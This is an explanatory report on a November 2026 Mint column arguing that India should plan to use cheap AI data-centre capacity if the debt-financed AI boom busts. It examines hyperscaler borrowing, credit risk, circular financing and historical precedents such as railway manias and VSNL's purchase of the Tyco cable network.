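# Mint's November 2026 argument that India should plan for cheap infrastructure left by the AI debt boom

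## The Mint column and the market events behind it

In the AI debt boom of 2025 and 2026, companies led by American technology firms have borrowed a growing share of the money they spend on building data centres for artificial intelligence. The European Central Bank has cited forecasts that capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment) by the biggest of these American firms could total about $5.5 trillion by 2030, according to *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026). In November 2026, a columnist in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, considered the possibility that the boom ends in a bust, a sharp fall in investment and asset prices in which some owners or lenders take losses. The columnist argued that a bust could leave cheap infrastructure behind and that India should plan to use it.

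The column contrasts two market figures. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy US share index, fell 5.5% on November 5, while Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue 103% higher than a year before. Nvidia published its figure on November 17, so the column probably appeared that day or later. The column's headline, author, exact date and historical comparisons are unconfirmed, so only its thesis and the two market figures can safely be attributed to it.

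### The argument in steps

Put in order, the case runs roughly like this:

1. Companies are paying for AI data centres more and more with debt.
2. Investors have taken fright, although sales of AI equipment are still soaring.
3. The boom could end in a bust.
4. A bust would leave the data centres and their equipment in place, and cheap.
5. India should plan now to use them.

The column's thesis covers the debt, a possible bust, the cheap infrastructure left behind and the advice to India. This report reconstructs the links between them. The weakest link is from a bad day on the stock market to a bust in data centres, because shares can fall a long way without any data centre being sold.

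The argument also depends on several conditions that the thesis leaves open. The equipment has to outlast the financial trouble and still be worth running. Its owners have to sell it, or at least cut their prices, when they might prefer to wait. People in India have to be able to use it. A half-empty data centre in Louisiana helps a company in Pune only if the chips can be shipped to India or the company can rent them over a network. India has to have money and customers while investors elsewhere are pulling back. The bust also has to come from overbuilding, which means building more capacity than customers will pay for at prices that cover its cost. Some other kinds of bust could make computing more expensive.

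The idea was circulating in India before the column. *The AI Investment Cycle*, a July 2026 paper from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, treats AI as a possible productive bubble, a boom in which many investors lose money but others keep using the assets it leaves behind. It cites as precedents the railways and dark fibre, which is unused optical cable laid by telecoms companies. Among other things, it advises India to adapt open-source models, arguing that this is a more durable investment than developing proprietary frontier models.

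Sunil Bharti Mittal, the chairman of Bharti Enterprises, cited the dot-com cycle in an interview that NDTV published on November 13. EconoTimes' *India Could Gain From U.S. AI Spending Cooldown, Mittal Says* (2026) reports that Mittal thinks a cooling of American investment could give India room to attract more computing and data-centre projects. His claim is related to the column's, but he is talking about new projects that might come to India, whereas the column is about capacity that already exists, wherever it is.

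### What the money builds

An AI data centre is a building full of chips, with a very large electricity supply and cooling system. Most of the computing happens on GPUs, chips that can do many simple calculations at once. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) compares making an AI system to cooking a meal, with GPUs as the stove and data (text, speech, images, records) as the ingredients. The processing capacity that trains and runs AI models is called compute. Customers commonly rent it by the GPU-hour, which is one chip for one hour. The IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's AI programme, offers GPUs to startups and researchers at a subsidised rate of about Rs 65 per GPU-hour.

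Compute has two main uses, training and inference. Training makes a model by running huge amounts of data through the chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. Hindustan Times' *Today's AI infrastructure could be toast tomorrow* (2026), an opinion piece published the day after the November 5 fall, says that training a leading model can take enormous computing resources, but using the model does not require making that investment again. Each answer still takes some chip time, so the need for compute grows with the number of users and how much they ask for.

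The same opinion piece describes one way overbuilding could happen. In its account, the AI giants are betting that customers will always rent AI. If AI becomes cheap enough for customers to own and run themselves, they have less reason to keep paying for it, and the big data centres lose tenants.

The largest builders are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta. They use some of the compute for their own products and rent out the rest. The large, profitable businesses they had before the AI boom paid for its first stage.

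### How a data centre gets paid for

Mansabdar, in *Making AI Equitable Requires Markets and Governments to Share the Gains*, writes that the money came first from those older businesses' spare cash, then from heavy borrowing, some of it secured against the GPUs themselves, and then increasingly from the sale of new shares. In July, Sridharan (2026) had described the turn to debt in *Beware the Debt-Fuelled AI Boom* and warned that much of the debt was opaquely structured. "Debt boom" therefore fairly describes the trend, though debt is only part of the funding.

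*Equity* is money from a company's owners. It comes from retained profits or the sale of new shares, and the company does not promise to repay it. If the data centre earns less than expected, the shareholders bear the loss.

*Bonds* are loans that investors can trade among themselves. The borrower owes interest and repayment on fixed dates, however much AI earns. A big company can sell both shares and bonds. According to *Dead Load*, an essay by a former Morgan Stanley portfolio manager (Rastogi, 2026), Alphabet raised about $62 billion from share sales and $85 billion from bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

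Under a *lease*, a technology company agrees to pay rent for a data centre that somebody else owns. The company does not record this commitment as debt in its accounts until the lease starts, even though it has already signed the contract.

*Private credit* is lending by investment funds, outside the banks and the public bond market. Its terms are often undisclosed, which makes it harder for outsiders to see how much each party could lose.

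Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana combines nearly all of these. In October 2025 Meta moved the project into a joint venture, keeping 20% while funds managed by the private-credit firm Blue Owl took 80%. The venture sold $27 billion of bonds to pay for construction. The bonds fall due after about 24 years, according to The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026), and the arrangement spares Meta most of the upfront cost. Meta will rent the campus for an initial four years. It also guarantees the venture's value for the first sixteen, as Rastogi explains, so Meta keeps most of the risk for a long time even though the bonds are on another balance sheet.

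Meta could leave after four years, but if the campus had lost value by then, Meta would have to make up the shortfall. In a bust, the bondholders could therefore get their money back even if the campus sold for very little. This guarantee lapses years before the bonds mature, and from then on the bondholders depend on the value of an ageing data centre.

Debt matters to the Mint argument because it can force a sale. Suppose a small company builds a data centre for $100 million, borrowing $80 million of it. Rents for compute then halve and the company cannot pay its interest. The lenders take the data centre and sell it for $40 million, so they lose half their loan and the shareholders lose everything. The buyer has to earn a return on only $40 million, and can rent out the same chips for much less than the first owner could. The rent does not fall by the full 60%, because electricity costs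 the buyer as much as before. A sale forced by debt or insolvency, usually below the cost of building, is called a distressed sale. An owner without debt could have kept the data centre, accepted whatever rent it could get, and waited for the market to improve.

### The fall of November 5

The November 5 sell-off was broad, and stocks more closely tied to AI chips fell much more. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026) gives the closing figures for the main indexes, and Rastogi gives the figure for chip companies.

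| Index | What it covers | Fall on November 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 30 large US companies | 3.4% |
| S&P 500 | about 500 large US companies | 4.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite | shares listed on Nasdaq, many of them technology | 5.5% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | US-listed chip companies | 12.25% |

The Nasdaq lost 1,421.52 points and closed at 24,315. All eleven sectors of the S&P 500 ended lower. The VIX, which measures how much investors expect share prices to move, rose almost 70% to its highest close since late March. The chip index had its worst day since March 2020, which left chip shares more than a third below their June peak.

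Reporters that day mostly blamed politics for the sell-off. The Democrats had just won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, and investors feared tighter limits on building data centres. Shares initially had their best post-midterm rally in 44 years, as Gioino (2026) recounts in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*. They then lost about $3 trillion in value as attention turned to the new Democratic governors, who might pause construction in their states. Compton (2026) gives the same explanation in *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns*. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Plunges 1,421 Points, Dow Slides 1,833 Points in Tech Rout* adds that shares were already expensive. Jay Hatfield, who runs the investment firm Infrastructure Capital Advisors, called the sell-off "a true panic" about chip stocks and a possible slowdown in AI building.

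Debt was not prominent in these explanations, which makes it hard to treat the day as a sign of the bust that the column has in mind. The column's argument depends on excess capacity, but investors on November 5 feared that too little would be built. A limit on new data centres hurts chip companies because their customers have fewer places to put chips, but it also makes existing data centres scarcer and so more expensive. Some chips might sell cheaply if they had no building to go into, but compute in general would not get cheaper.

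Rastogi thinks the pressure on the boom is coming from inside it, because companies have promised to spend more than the cash they earn. If so, a fall in share prices does real damage, because companies that rely on investors find it harder to raise money. Optimists, by Rastogi's account, took comfort from the investor George Soros's theory of bubbles, in which outside shocks test a boom and each test it survives strengthens the belief behind it. On that theory, November 5 was one more test. Rastogi's explanation fits the column much better than the election story does, but it is an interpretation of the companies' accounts, and one day's price movements can't show whether it is right.

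### Nvidia's quarter

Twelve days later, by contrast, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier and $96.2 billion in the previous quarter. Sales to data centres made up $107.6 billion of this, a rise of 110% in a year. Net income was $65.3 billion, about 56% of revenue. The company forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

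The $130 billion forecast is a record, but it implies slower growth. It is about 12% above the last quarter's $115.8 billion, compared with a 20% rise the quarter before. Companies often forecast cautiously, so the difference doesn't matter much, but even a forecast this large can leave investors wondering how long the pace can last.

### Why both can be true

Falling share prices are consistent with soaring sales, partly because of timing. Nvidia's quarter closed eleven days before the November 5 fall, so nothing that happened that day could have affected that quarter's sales.

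The larger part is that revenue records what customers have already bought, and a share price reflects the profit that investors expect in all the years to come. A standard textbook formula makes the point. Take a company that pays all its profit to its shareholders, and whose profit grows at a steady rate *g* for ever. If investors want a yearly return of *r* on their money, the company is worth

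value = next year's profit ÷ (*r* − *g*)

Suppose a company will make a profit of $100 next year, and investors want a 9% return and expect growth of 5%. The company is worth 100 ÷ 0.04, or $2,500. If investors lower their growth forecast to 4% and nothing else changes, the value falls by a fifth, to 100 ÷ 0.05, or $2,000. In this example, cutting expected growth by only a little more than half a percentage point would lower the value by 12.25%, the size of the drop in chip shares.

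A rise in *r* has the same effect. If investors want a 10% return instead of 9%, with growth still at 5%, the company is again worth $2,000. Investors tend to want more when safe investments pay more. Croucher points out that in the week of Nvidia's results, ten-year US government bonds were yielding close to 5% and the Federal Reserve was still raising interest rates.

Nvidia was an even starker case that week than the one in the column. It announced that its revenue had doubled, and its shares fell 23%. The Nasdaq lost 10%, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. Nvidia's shares fell partly because Jensen Huang, its co-founder, had quit as chief executive that month amid a personal scandal. (The board brought him back on November 23 and the shares soared.) Croucher doesn't think one company's crisis can explain a fall across the whole market, and sees the fall as investors' judgment of how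 companies finance AI, not of whether the technology works. On this view, AI can thrive while many of the companies that paid for it struggle, and the Mint column's argument relies on a similar assumption.

Nearly all of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centres, and buyers record most of these purchases as capital expenditure. The 103% figure is therefore evidence that companies are spending heavily on AI infrastructure, but not that their own customers will pay enough to cover the cost. If the hyperscalers were overbuilding, Nvidia's sales would look just as good until the quarter in which orders fell.

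## How to judge whether a bust is likely

Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that the AI debt boom ends in a bust, but a planner can check how much the builders owe, whether the data centres earn enough to cover their cost, how often similar booms have ended badly, and how much of the demand the industry funds itself. The answers are mixed, partly because "bust" covers several events, only one of which would make compute cheap.

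### How much the builders owe

At the start of December, the credit rating agency Moody's issued new forecasts for Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave, a much smaller company that rents out AI chips. It expects their combined capital expenditure to reach $800 billion in 2026 and pass $1 trillion in 2027. The six generated $644 billion of cash after dividends in the twelve months to June, according to 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026). The periods don't match exactly, but on these figures about a fifth of this year's spending has to come from savings or investors.

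Som (2026), in *AI*, a column in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, says new debt rose from about 9% of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure in the 2024 financial year to about 32% by the middle of 2026. Som doesn't say who calculated this, so the rise is more useful than the exact percentages. FI Desk's *Ratings & Analysis* reports that S&P Global, another rating agency, counted $115 billion of new debt from the hyperscalers in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $70 billion in the whole of 2025.

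Totals for the year are less certain. S&P counts nearly $300 billion of bonds from the leading cloud companies in the first nine months, according to *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (冀, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The figures for four companies in 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026) add up to only $158 billion. They include $45 billion for Alphabet, while Rastogi gives $85 billion. The counts cover different companies and probably different kinds of debt.

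The companies have promised to pay far more than they have borrowed. Moody's put the debt of the five largest at about $770 billion in the middle of the year. They also had $2.8 trillion of commitments, including $1 trillion for data-centre leases that had not started. Most of these commitments were outside Moody's measure of debt. Commitments were $350 billion in 2023, according to All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026). Xinhua's *国际观察丨美科技巨头隐性债务风险令市场担忧* (刘, 2026) reports a higher figure from JPMorgan in November, $4.49 trillion.

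Rastogi compares the four biggest spenders' debt and commitments with the cash available to meet them. These obligations come to about $3.1 trillion, or 4.6 times the $677 billion in cash that the companies' operations generate in a year. The ratio was between 1.0 and 1.2 in the years Rastogi gives from 2019 to 2023, and had reached 1.9 by the end of 2025. It is now 6.7 for Meta and 2.6 for Amazon. The companies will pay these sums over many years, and Rastogi thinks none of the four is close to default. But in the September quarter, only Microsoft paid for its building out of its operating cash. Amazon spent $77 billion, while its operations brought in $42 billion.

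The weaker borrowers are in a much worse position. Lenders can insure a company's debt with a credit default swap, which pays out if the company defaults. October figures from S&P's data arm, cited by 刘, show that five-year swaps on CoreWeave's debt at one point cost more than 1,100 basis points, or 11% of the insured amount each year. They also put CoreWeave's chance of default within five years at about 64%, up from 30% a year earlier.

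A rough calculation reproduces that figure. Traders commonly assume that lenders would recover 40% of their money in a default. The seller of insurance on $100 of debt would then lose $60, so $11 a year is a fair price if the yearly chance of default is 11 ÷ 60, or about 18%. The chance of getting through five years without a default is 0.817 to the fifth power, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of default. The real chance is probably lower, because the seller also charges extra for taking the risk.

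Oracle is bigger and safer, but 杨 reports in *标普全球警告：美国科技巨头AI相关负债或超已知规模* that S&P cut its rating in July to BBB-, the lowest investment grade, because of high AI spending and an uncertain path to profit. Another cut would turn about $117 billion of Oracle's bonds into junk bonds, according to 鲍 in *标普罕见拉响AI基建信用警报*. Many funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade debt, so they would have to sell. S&P moved even Meta's outlook to negative on October 30.

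Creditors had been getting more nervous for months. Carrier Management (2026) reported that in July Fitch Ratings named an AI-related market correction and the conflict between the United States and Iran as the two dominant short-term risks to credit. According to Deep News' *Credit Ratings for AI Data Center Bonds Show Stark Divergence*, a Fitch director also complained that buyers of data-centre bonds looked only at which technology company backed the lease. The contract terms matter a great deal too. For example, the guarantee behind Meta's Hyperion bonds lapses years before the bonds mature.

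New AI borrowing worldwide fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. By November, some banks that had been keen to lend were hesitating even over projects guaranteed by a leading technology company, according to a Reuters report that 刘 cites. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026), head of North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, thinks credit may set the pace of the whole build-out.

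So far, credit seems to be tightening mainly for weak borrowers. Moody's thinks most of the technology giants can carry more debt, and that more of the risk is moving to the banks, private-credit funds and other investors that finance data centres. S&P said in early December that credit was unlikely to shut off entirely, but that weaker borrowers could pay more and lose access sooner, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026).

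### Whether the income covers the cost

A company can carry a lot of debt if the assets it buys earn enough. In *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, a post for the research newsletter Exponential View, Warren and Gildea (2026) estimate that AI infrastructure revenue is 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres in service today.

The next two years look harder. To cover the data centres that companies have already committed to for that period, revenue would have to grow 64% a year, reaching about 2.7 times today's level after two years (1.64 × 1.64). If "covering" means that revenue just equals cost, the yearly cost would reach nearly four times today's level (about 1.43 × 2.7).

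| Revenue growth per year | Revenue after two years, compared with today | Share of the cost covered |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 times | 63% |
| 50% | 2.25 times | 84% |
| 64% | 2.7 times | 100% |
| 80% | 3.2 times | 120% |

Even growth of 50% a year would leave about a sixth of the cost uncovered. The table assumes that companies finish everything they have committed to, but Warren and Gildea point out that buyers can still cut orders for chips that Nvidia and others have yet to deliver. Such cuts would hurt the chipmakers first and shrink any surplus of compute.

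The post doesn't explain how the 143% was calculated, which matters because such estimates are sensitive to accounting choices. A data centre's yearly cost includes power, staff, interest and a share of what the owner paid for the chips and the building. That share depends on the chips' useful life, the number of years they are worth running. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the yearly cost is chips, spread over six years. If the chips last only four years, the chip cost rises by half, the total cost rises by a quarter, and the cover falls from 143% to 114%. If they last three years, it falls to 95%, and the data centres lose money even if they keep all their customers.

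Rastogi's calculation is much gloomier. It updates one made in 2024 by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital. The four biggest spenders plan more than $700 billion of capital expenditure this year. Cahn's method doubles the cost of the data centres to allow for the margin that the companies using them need to earn, so the required revenue is about $1.4 trillion a year. OpenAI, which Rastogi describes as the largest company selling AI directly, is bringing in revenue at a rate of about $50 billion a year.

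These two estimates can both be roughly right. Warren and Gildea compare today's revenue with the cost of data centres already running, while Rastogi compares the sales needed from AI's users with a year's spending on new ones, many of which have yet to open. Rastogi's doubling is also crude, and a year's construction spending covers more than one year's costs because buildings and their power supplies last for many years.

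Better figures would have to come from the companies. According to 鲍, S&P looked for them and found that none of the six largest cloud companies had quantified the return on its AI investment. S&P therefore bases its ratings on the assumption that some of the world's biggest technology companies probably know what they are doing.

### How often similar booms have ended badly

The same post reports that Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that needed a physical build-out. Three in four ended in a bust. Examples include British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. When a bust followed, share prices fell by a median of 58% over the three years after the peak.

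The median fall of 58% covers only the booms that ended in busts. Half of those busts were deeper, so a fall of more than 58% followed roughly 37.5% of all the booms (0.75 × 0.5), assuming share prices exist for nearly all of them.

Warren and Gildea do not state in their summary how Gildea chose the technologies or defined a boom or a bust. Those choices could push the result up. A spectacular collapse leaves a record in newspapers, lawsuits and parliamentary inquiries, whereas a technology that spread quickly and then settled down may never be recorded as a boom. A definition of a boom that required share prices to peak and then drop sharply would guarantee a bust in almost every case. Many of the 200 cases may also have collapsed in the same few financial panics, in which case they amount to far fewer than 200 independent pieces of evidence.

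The study counted busts in three in four of 200 booms, or 150. If it missed 50 booms that ended quietly, the rate drops to 150 in 250, or 60%. If it missed 100, the rate drops to half. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but the study would have to have missed many more quiet endings for busts to be rare.

How often past booms ended in busts doesn't show when the next bust will come. Som reported in August that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put the chance of an AI bubble bursting by the end of 2026 at about 18%. That is compatible with the historical record, because a yearly chance of only 13% adds up to three in four over ten years. A planner could accept both the market odds and the historical rate and still not know whether to expect the bust in 2027 or 2033.

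AI also differs from the average case. Warren and Gildea find that it shares two features with past busts. Investors can buy shares in companies that do nothing but AI, and outside money, much of it debt, is paying for the building. But in past busts, companies built before they had enough paying customers, and Warren and Gildea estimate that AI companies so far have not. That is a good reason to put the odds of a bust somewhat below three in four for now. Their estimate depends on the revenue figure, though, and some of that revenue may come from the industry itself.

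### When suppliers pay for their own sales

In circular finance, a supplier's money comes back to it as sales. In an example with invented numbers, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI lab. The lab signs a five-year contract to rent compute from a cloud company for $10 billion a year. The cloud company shows the contract to its lenders, borrows $30 billion and spends all of it on the chipmaker's chips.

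For the first year, all three companies look healthy, even though no one has yet paid to use AI. The chipmaker reports $30 billion of sales, the cloud company has $50 billion of contracted business, and the lab pays its rent on time with the chipmaker's $10 billion.

In the second year the lab needs $10 billion from its customers. If they pay it, the chipmaker's investment was ordinary early funding for a company that succeeded. If they pay only $4 billion, the lab must raise the other $6 billion a year from investors. Once investors refuse, the cloud company loses its rent and can't repay its loans, its lenders take the chips, and the chipmaker loses a customer and its investment at about the same time.

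A guarantee can have the same effect without any cash upfront. When the chipmaker promises to cover the rent if the lab fails, lenders will lend, and the chipmaker pays nothing unless the lab fails.

Real deals combine these pieces. At a former uranium enrichment plant in Ohio, a SoftBank company is paying for data centres with eight gigawatts of computing capacity. OpenAI will rent them, and Nvidia will supply the chips and also backs the lease, which is worth on the order of $100 billion. In another chain, TeraWulf builds and runs data centres, the startup Fluidstack rents the compute to serve large AI customers, and Alphabet backs part of Fluidstack's lease and holds shares in TeraWulf. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years.

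The demand may still be real. Suppliers often lend to good customers who are short of cash, and a lab with fast-growing sales may well earn enough to cover its costs. But outsiders can't easily tell how many of the orders would remain if the suppliers withdrew their financing. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia Has Become a Banker to the AI Boom* (2026) warns that the financial engineering Nvidia uses to keep its revenue growing could eventually cause real pain. Jones (2026) reported in October, in *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*, that S&P thinks the biggest technology companies probably have more AI-linked liabilities than outsiders know about, although its top analyst for the sector saw no need to change any ratings.

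Circular finance also makes the 143% less reassuring. A data centre counts a lab's rent as revenue whether the lab pays it from subscriptions or from its investors' money, so the difference appears only when the investors stop funding the lab.

### Nvidia's share price as evidence

Share prices are a poor substitute for these checks because they can swing widely within weeks. Kaul (2026) recounts in *Jensen Huang, the Pied Piper of AI, is back* that Nvidia's shares fell 47.5%, from a record close of $239.2 on October 6 to $125.5 on November 20. On Monday, November 23, the board reinstated Huang as chief executive, twelve days after his resignation, and the shares closed up 31.5% at $165.1. They fell 5.9% on Tuesday.

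Monday's rise added around $1 trillion to Nvidia's market value. The outlook for AI data centres is unlikely to have improved by nearly that much over a weekend. Huang's troubles can't explain the whole movement either. The shares had been below their record for five weeks before the resignation, and after Monday's jump they were still 31% short of it. The price reflected a personal scandal, the midterm elections, interest rates and doubts about AI spending, and an outsider has no good way to separate their effects.

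Other prices that week were also hard to interpret. On November 19, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, although it had lost $104 billion in nine months. It ended the day worth about $1.76 trillion, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). A day later, Nvidia closed at its low and the three main US share indexes were all in a correction, which usually means a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak.

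Share prices directly affect the boom in one way, by making it easier or harder to raise money. Anthropic told US regulators, in a filing that Kaul quotes, that its supply of compute depends on raising capital on good terms. A long slump in share prices could therefore slow construction even if the worries behind it all turned out to be wrong.

### Demand and payback

There is strong evidence that demand is real. Moody's expects no weakening in demand for AI compute in 2027, and thinks shortages of chips and power will make data centres slower and more expensive to build. In earlier slides, Moody's Ratings put the backlog of contracted business at five cloud companies at more than $1.6 trillion, triple the level of two years before. 中财网 reports that the big cloud companies' yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have risen by $323 billion since late 2024, while their debt has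 risen by $365 billion.

People can accept all of this and still expect a bust. Global Rift accepts that the revenue is real and growing fast, and questions only whether it can grow fast enough to pay for the build-out. The contracted business includes promises from AI labs that still depend on investors. The profit forecasts in 中财网's report assume growth of 30% a year until 2029, with the companies' free cash flow (the cash left after capital expenditure) bottoming out at minus $200 billion in 2027. 刘 reports that Gary Gensler, a former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told interviewers that AI is already in a bubble and that a correction could hit as hard as the dot-com crash. Gensler expects the big technology companies to cope much better than the small cloud firms that have borrowed heavily.

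Whether a bust comes depends largely on how long revenue can keep growing by 64% a year, and on whether lenders will wait if growth slows. On the present evidence, a credit squeeze on the weaker companies has already begun, and a much bigger bust in the next few years is a serious possibility. A general surplus of compute has not appeared.

### Shares, credit and capacity

Mint's argument depends on a glut of computing capacity, but "bust" can also mean a fall in share prices or a credit crisis, and the three have very different effects on someone who wants to rent a GPU.

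| Kind of bust | What happens | What to watch | Effect on the price of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in shares | Investors pay less for the same companies | Share prices | Little direct effect |
| Credit crisis | Lenders refuse new loans or charge much more | Swap prices, bond sales, cancelled projects | Can push it up, because companies build less |
| Glut of capacity | Owners have more compute than customers will pay for at prices that cover its cost | Rents per GPU-hour, idle chips | Pushes it down |

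Moody's has modelled a bust that would do India little good. Its scenario is a 40% drop in valuations, similar to the dot-com crash. Demand for AI services and computing power keeps growing, but funding becomes scarce, according to Investment Executive's *The scariest prompt is an AI bubble popping*. Data centre rents could rise because fewer new centres would open. Moody's also thought Microsoft and Alphabet could buy AI startups at a discount, as ThinkAdvisor's *AI contagion channels show huge economic risk if bubble bursts* (2026) reported in January, so companies with cash would get the first chance at any bargains.

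Rents fall when owners have to compete for tenants, so even a distressed sale doesn't lower them by itself. Someone who buys a data centre for 40% of its building cost can afford to charge less, but while customers are queuing for chips, the buyer will charge the market rent and keep the difference.

One kind of bust can still lead to another. Moody's expects the loss of funding to slow the development of new models at labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and labs that train less rent less compute. If the labs account for enough of the demand, a credit crisis could leave data centres empty and cause the glut. A fall in share prices could also cause it indirectly. Fitch modelled a 35% drop in US share prices over six months and found that it would push the US economy into recession, with output down 0.6% in 2027, according to Investment Executive's *Global economy vulnerable to market correction*.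 Companies may well cut AI spending in a recession.

American railways in the nineteenth century went through overbuilding and a credit failure together. They borrowed heavily to lay more track than the country then needed, until they had more bonds to sell than investors wanted to buy. Many went bankrupt and brought down one of New York's biggest banks, and the panic of 1873 followed, as EconoFact explains. By then, the track was already laid. The order of events matters for AI too. If lenders pull out early, they leave half-built sites and a shortage of compute. Cheap compute is more likely if the money lasts until companies have finished the data centres they have committed to, and revenue then grows too slowly to pay for them.

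## What earlier overbuilding left behind, and who gained

Railways and optical fibre are the usual precedents for a productive bubble. When those booms collapsed, a few outside companies with cash bought whole networks for a small fraction of their cost, and many more customers used the networks at lower prices. Indian buyers and customers both gained in these ways after the fibre bust, which makes that bust the closest precedent for the Mint argument.

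### Railways

Britain's railway mania peaked in 1845–46, when planned investment in railways reached about 7% of GDP, roughly half of all investment. In 1845 Parliament authorised around 3,000 miles of track, nearly as much as in the previous fifteen years. According to *The AI Investment Cycle*, promoters promised dividends of 10%, but investors got about 2% on average.

The investors included Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters. The mathematician Odlyzko argues in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) that they could have known better, because trustworthy figures available at the time showed that demand would be too low.

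By 1850 Britain had a 6,000-mile rail network linking its main cities. Odlyzko (2016) notes that people then and since have thought it inefficient, though a central plan might well have produced something worse, because hardly anyone in the 1840s understood what railways would be used for. The losses did not put investors off for good. According to Odlyzko (2024), *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation*, another mania in the 1860s added about as much track as the one in the 1840s and relied on financial inventions resembling those behind the 2008 crisis.

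Passengers and manufacturers near the railway lines benefited without having to buy them, but a merchant in Bombay could not use a surplus line in Lancashire.

American railroads relied more on bonds, and their busts were harsher. Panics struck in 1873 and 1893, the second beginning with the failure of the Philadelphia and Reading Railroad. By 1897, companies controlling about a third of the country's track had gone bankrupt. The banker J. P. Morgan reorganised many of the survivors, and the network carried American freight and passengers for another half-century. Andrew Carnegie, who made steel rails, did far better than most railroad investors and sold his company to Morgan in 1901 for about $480 million. *The AI Investment Cycle* compares Nvidia's position to Carnegie's but warns that a supplier's shares can still be overpriced.

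### The fibre boom and Global Crossing

Between about 1996 and 2001, telecoms companies also overbuilt optical cable networks. In the United States they laid around 80 million miles of fibre, and at the peak an estimated 85% to 95% of it was unused. Traffic took about a decade to grow enough to use the surplus.

Global Crossing, founded in 1997, was one of the biggest builders. It built a worldwide network for more than $10 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asia Global Crossing Files for Bankruptcy*. Global Crossing's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2002, explains that the company had planned to fund further expansion by selling capacity on the finished cables. Rivals were building too, so prices fell, and investors then stopped putting in money. Demand was still growing strongly in 2001, but less than the industry had forecast. Global Crossing completed its core network that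 year and filed for bankruptcy in January 2002.

The company blamed the fall in prices partly on overbuilding and partly on better optical equipment, which had made each circuit cheaper to provide. Some of the later drop in bandwidth prices would therefore have happened without a bust.

In August 2002 two Asian companies, Hutchison Telecommunications and ST Telemedia, agreed to pay $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganised Global Crossing. Creditors got the other shares and about $523 million in cash, and the old shareholders got nothing. The company cut its workforce from about 9,750 to 5,250 in less than two years. Gary Winnick, the financier behind the company, had sold more than $575 million of shares before its decline.

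The buyers also needed approval from the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. The committee would not approve a deal that included Hutchison, so Hutchison withdrew and ST Telemedia, which the government of Singapore indirectly owned, took the whole stake. The last approval came more than twenty months after the bankruptcy filing.

Global Crossing's Asian subsidiary owed $2.6 billion when it filed for bankruptcy later in 2002. It agreed to sell its network to a group led by China Netcom, a Chinese state company, for $120 million in cash. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times that the buyers of both businesses were getting superb assets for very little. Others pointed out that leasing capacity had become cheaper than owning a long-distance network, which matters to anyone planning for a glut.

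### VSNL buys the Tyco Global Network

Videsh Sanchar Nigam Limited (VSNL) was the Indian state's monopoly provider of international telecoms until 2002, when the government sold control of it to the Tata group in February and ended the monopoly in April. Two and a half years later, VSNL agreed to buy an undersea network from the conglomerate Tyco for $130 million, according to Tyco International's *Tyco To Sell Its Tyco Global Network To India's VSNL* (2004). VSNL's *Form 20-F*, an annual report to US regulators, records a final figure of $120 million in cash plus $18 million in acquisition costs.

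Tyco's subsea network had 60,000 km of cable across three continents. Alan Mauldin, an analyst at the research firm TeleGeography, estimated in Le Maistre's *VSNL Buys Tyco's Subsea Network* that it had cost about $3 billion to build. A Tata executive quoted in Business Standard's *VSNL acquires Tyco for $130 million* put the assets at almost $2.5 billion and said the unlit capacity was ten times what customers were using. The $130 million VSNL paid was around 5% of either figure.

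VSNL could afford the price of Rs 585 crore (a crore is ten million) because it had money when most telecoms companies did not. It had Rs 1,600 crore in cash and expected another Rs 780 crore from selling its stake in the satellite company Intelsat.

The low price reflected real problems. In its 2003 results, Tyco International reported a $117 million operating loss on the network for that year. At that rate, the buyer's losses would equal the purchase price in about thirteen months, although part of the loss may have been depreciation, which would be lower for a new owner who had paid so little. Mauldin warned that undersea networks are expensive to maintain and that capacity was selling very cheaply, so a low purchase price did not guarantee a profit. VSNL told investors to expect prices to keep falling.

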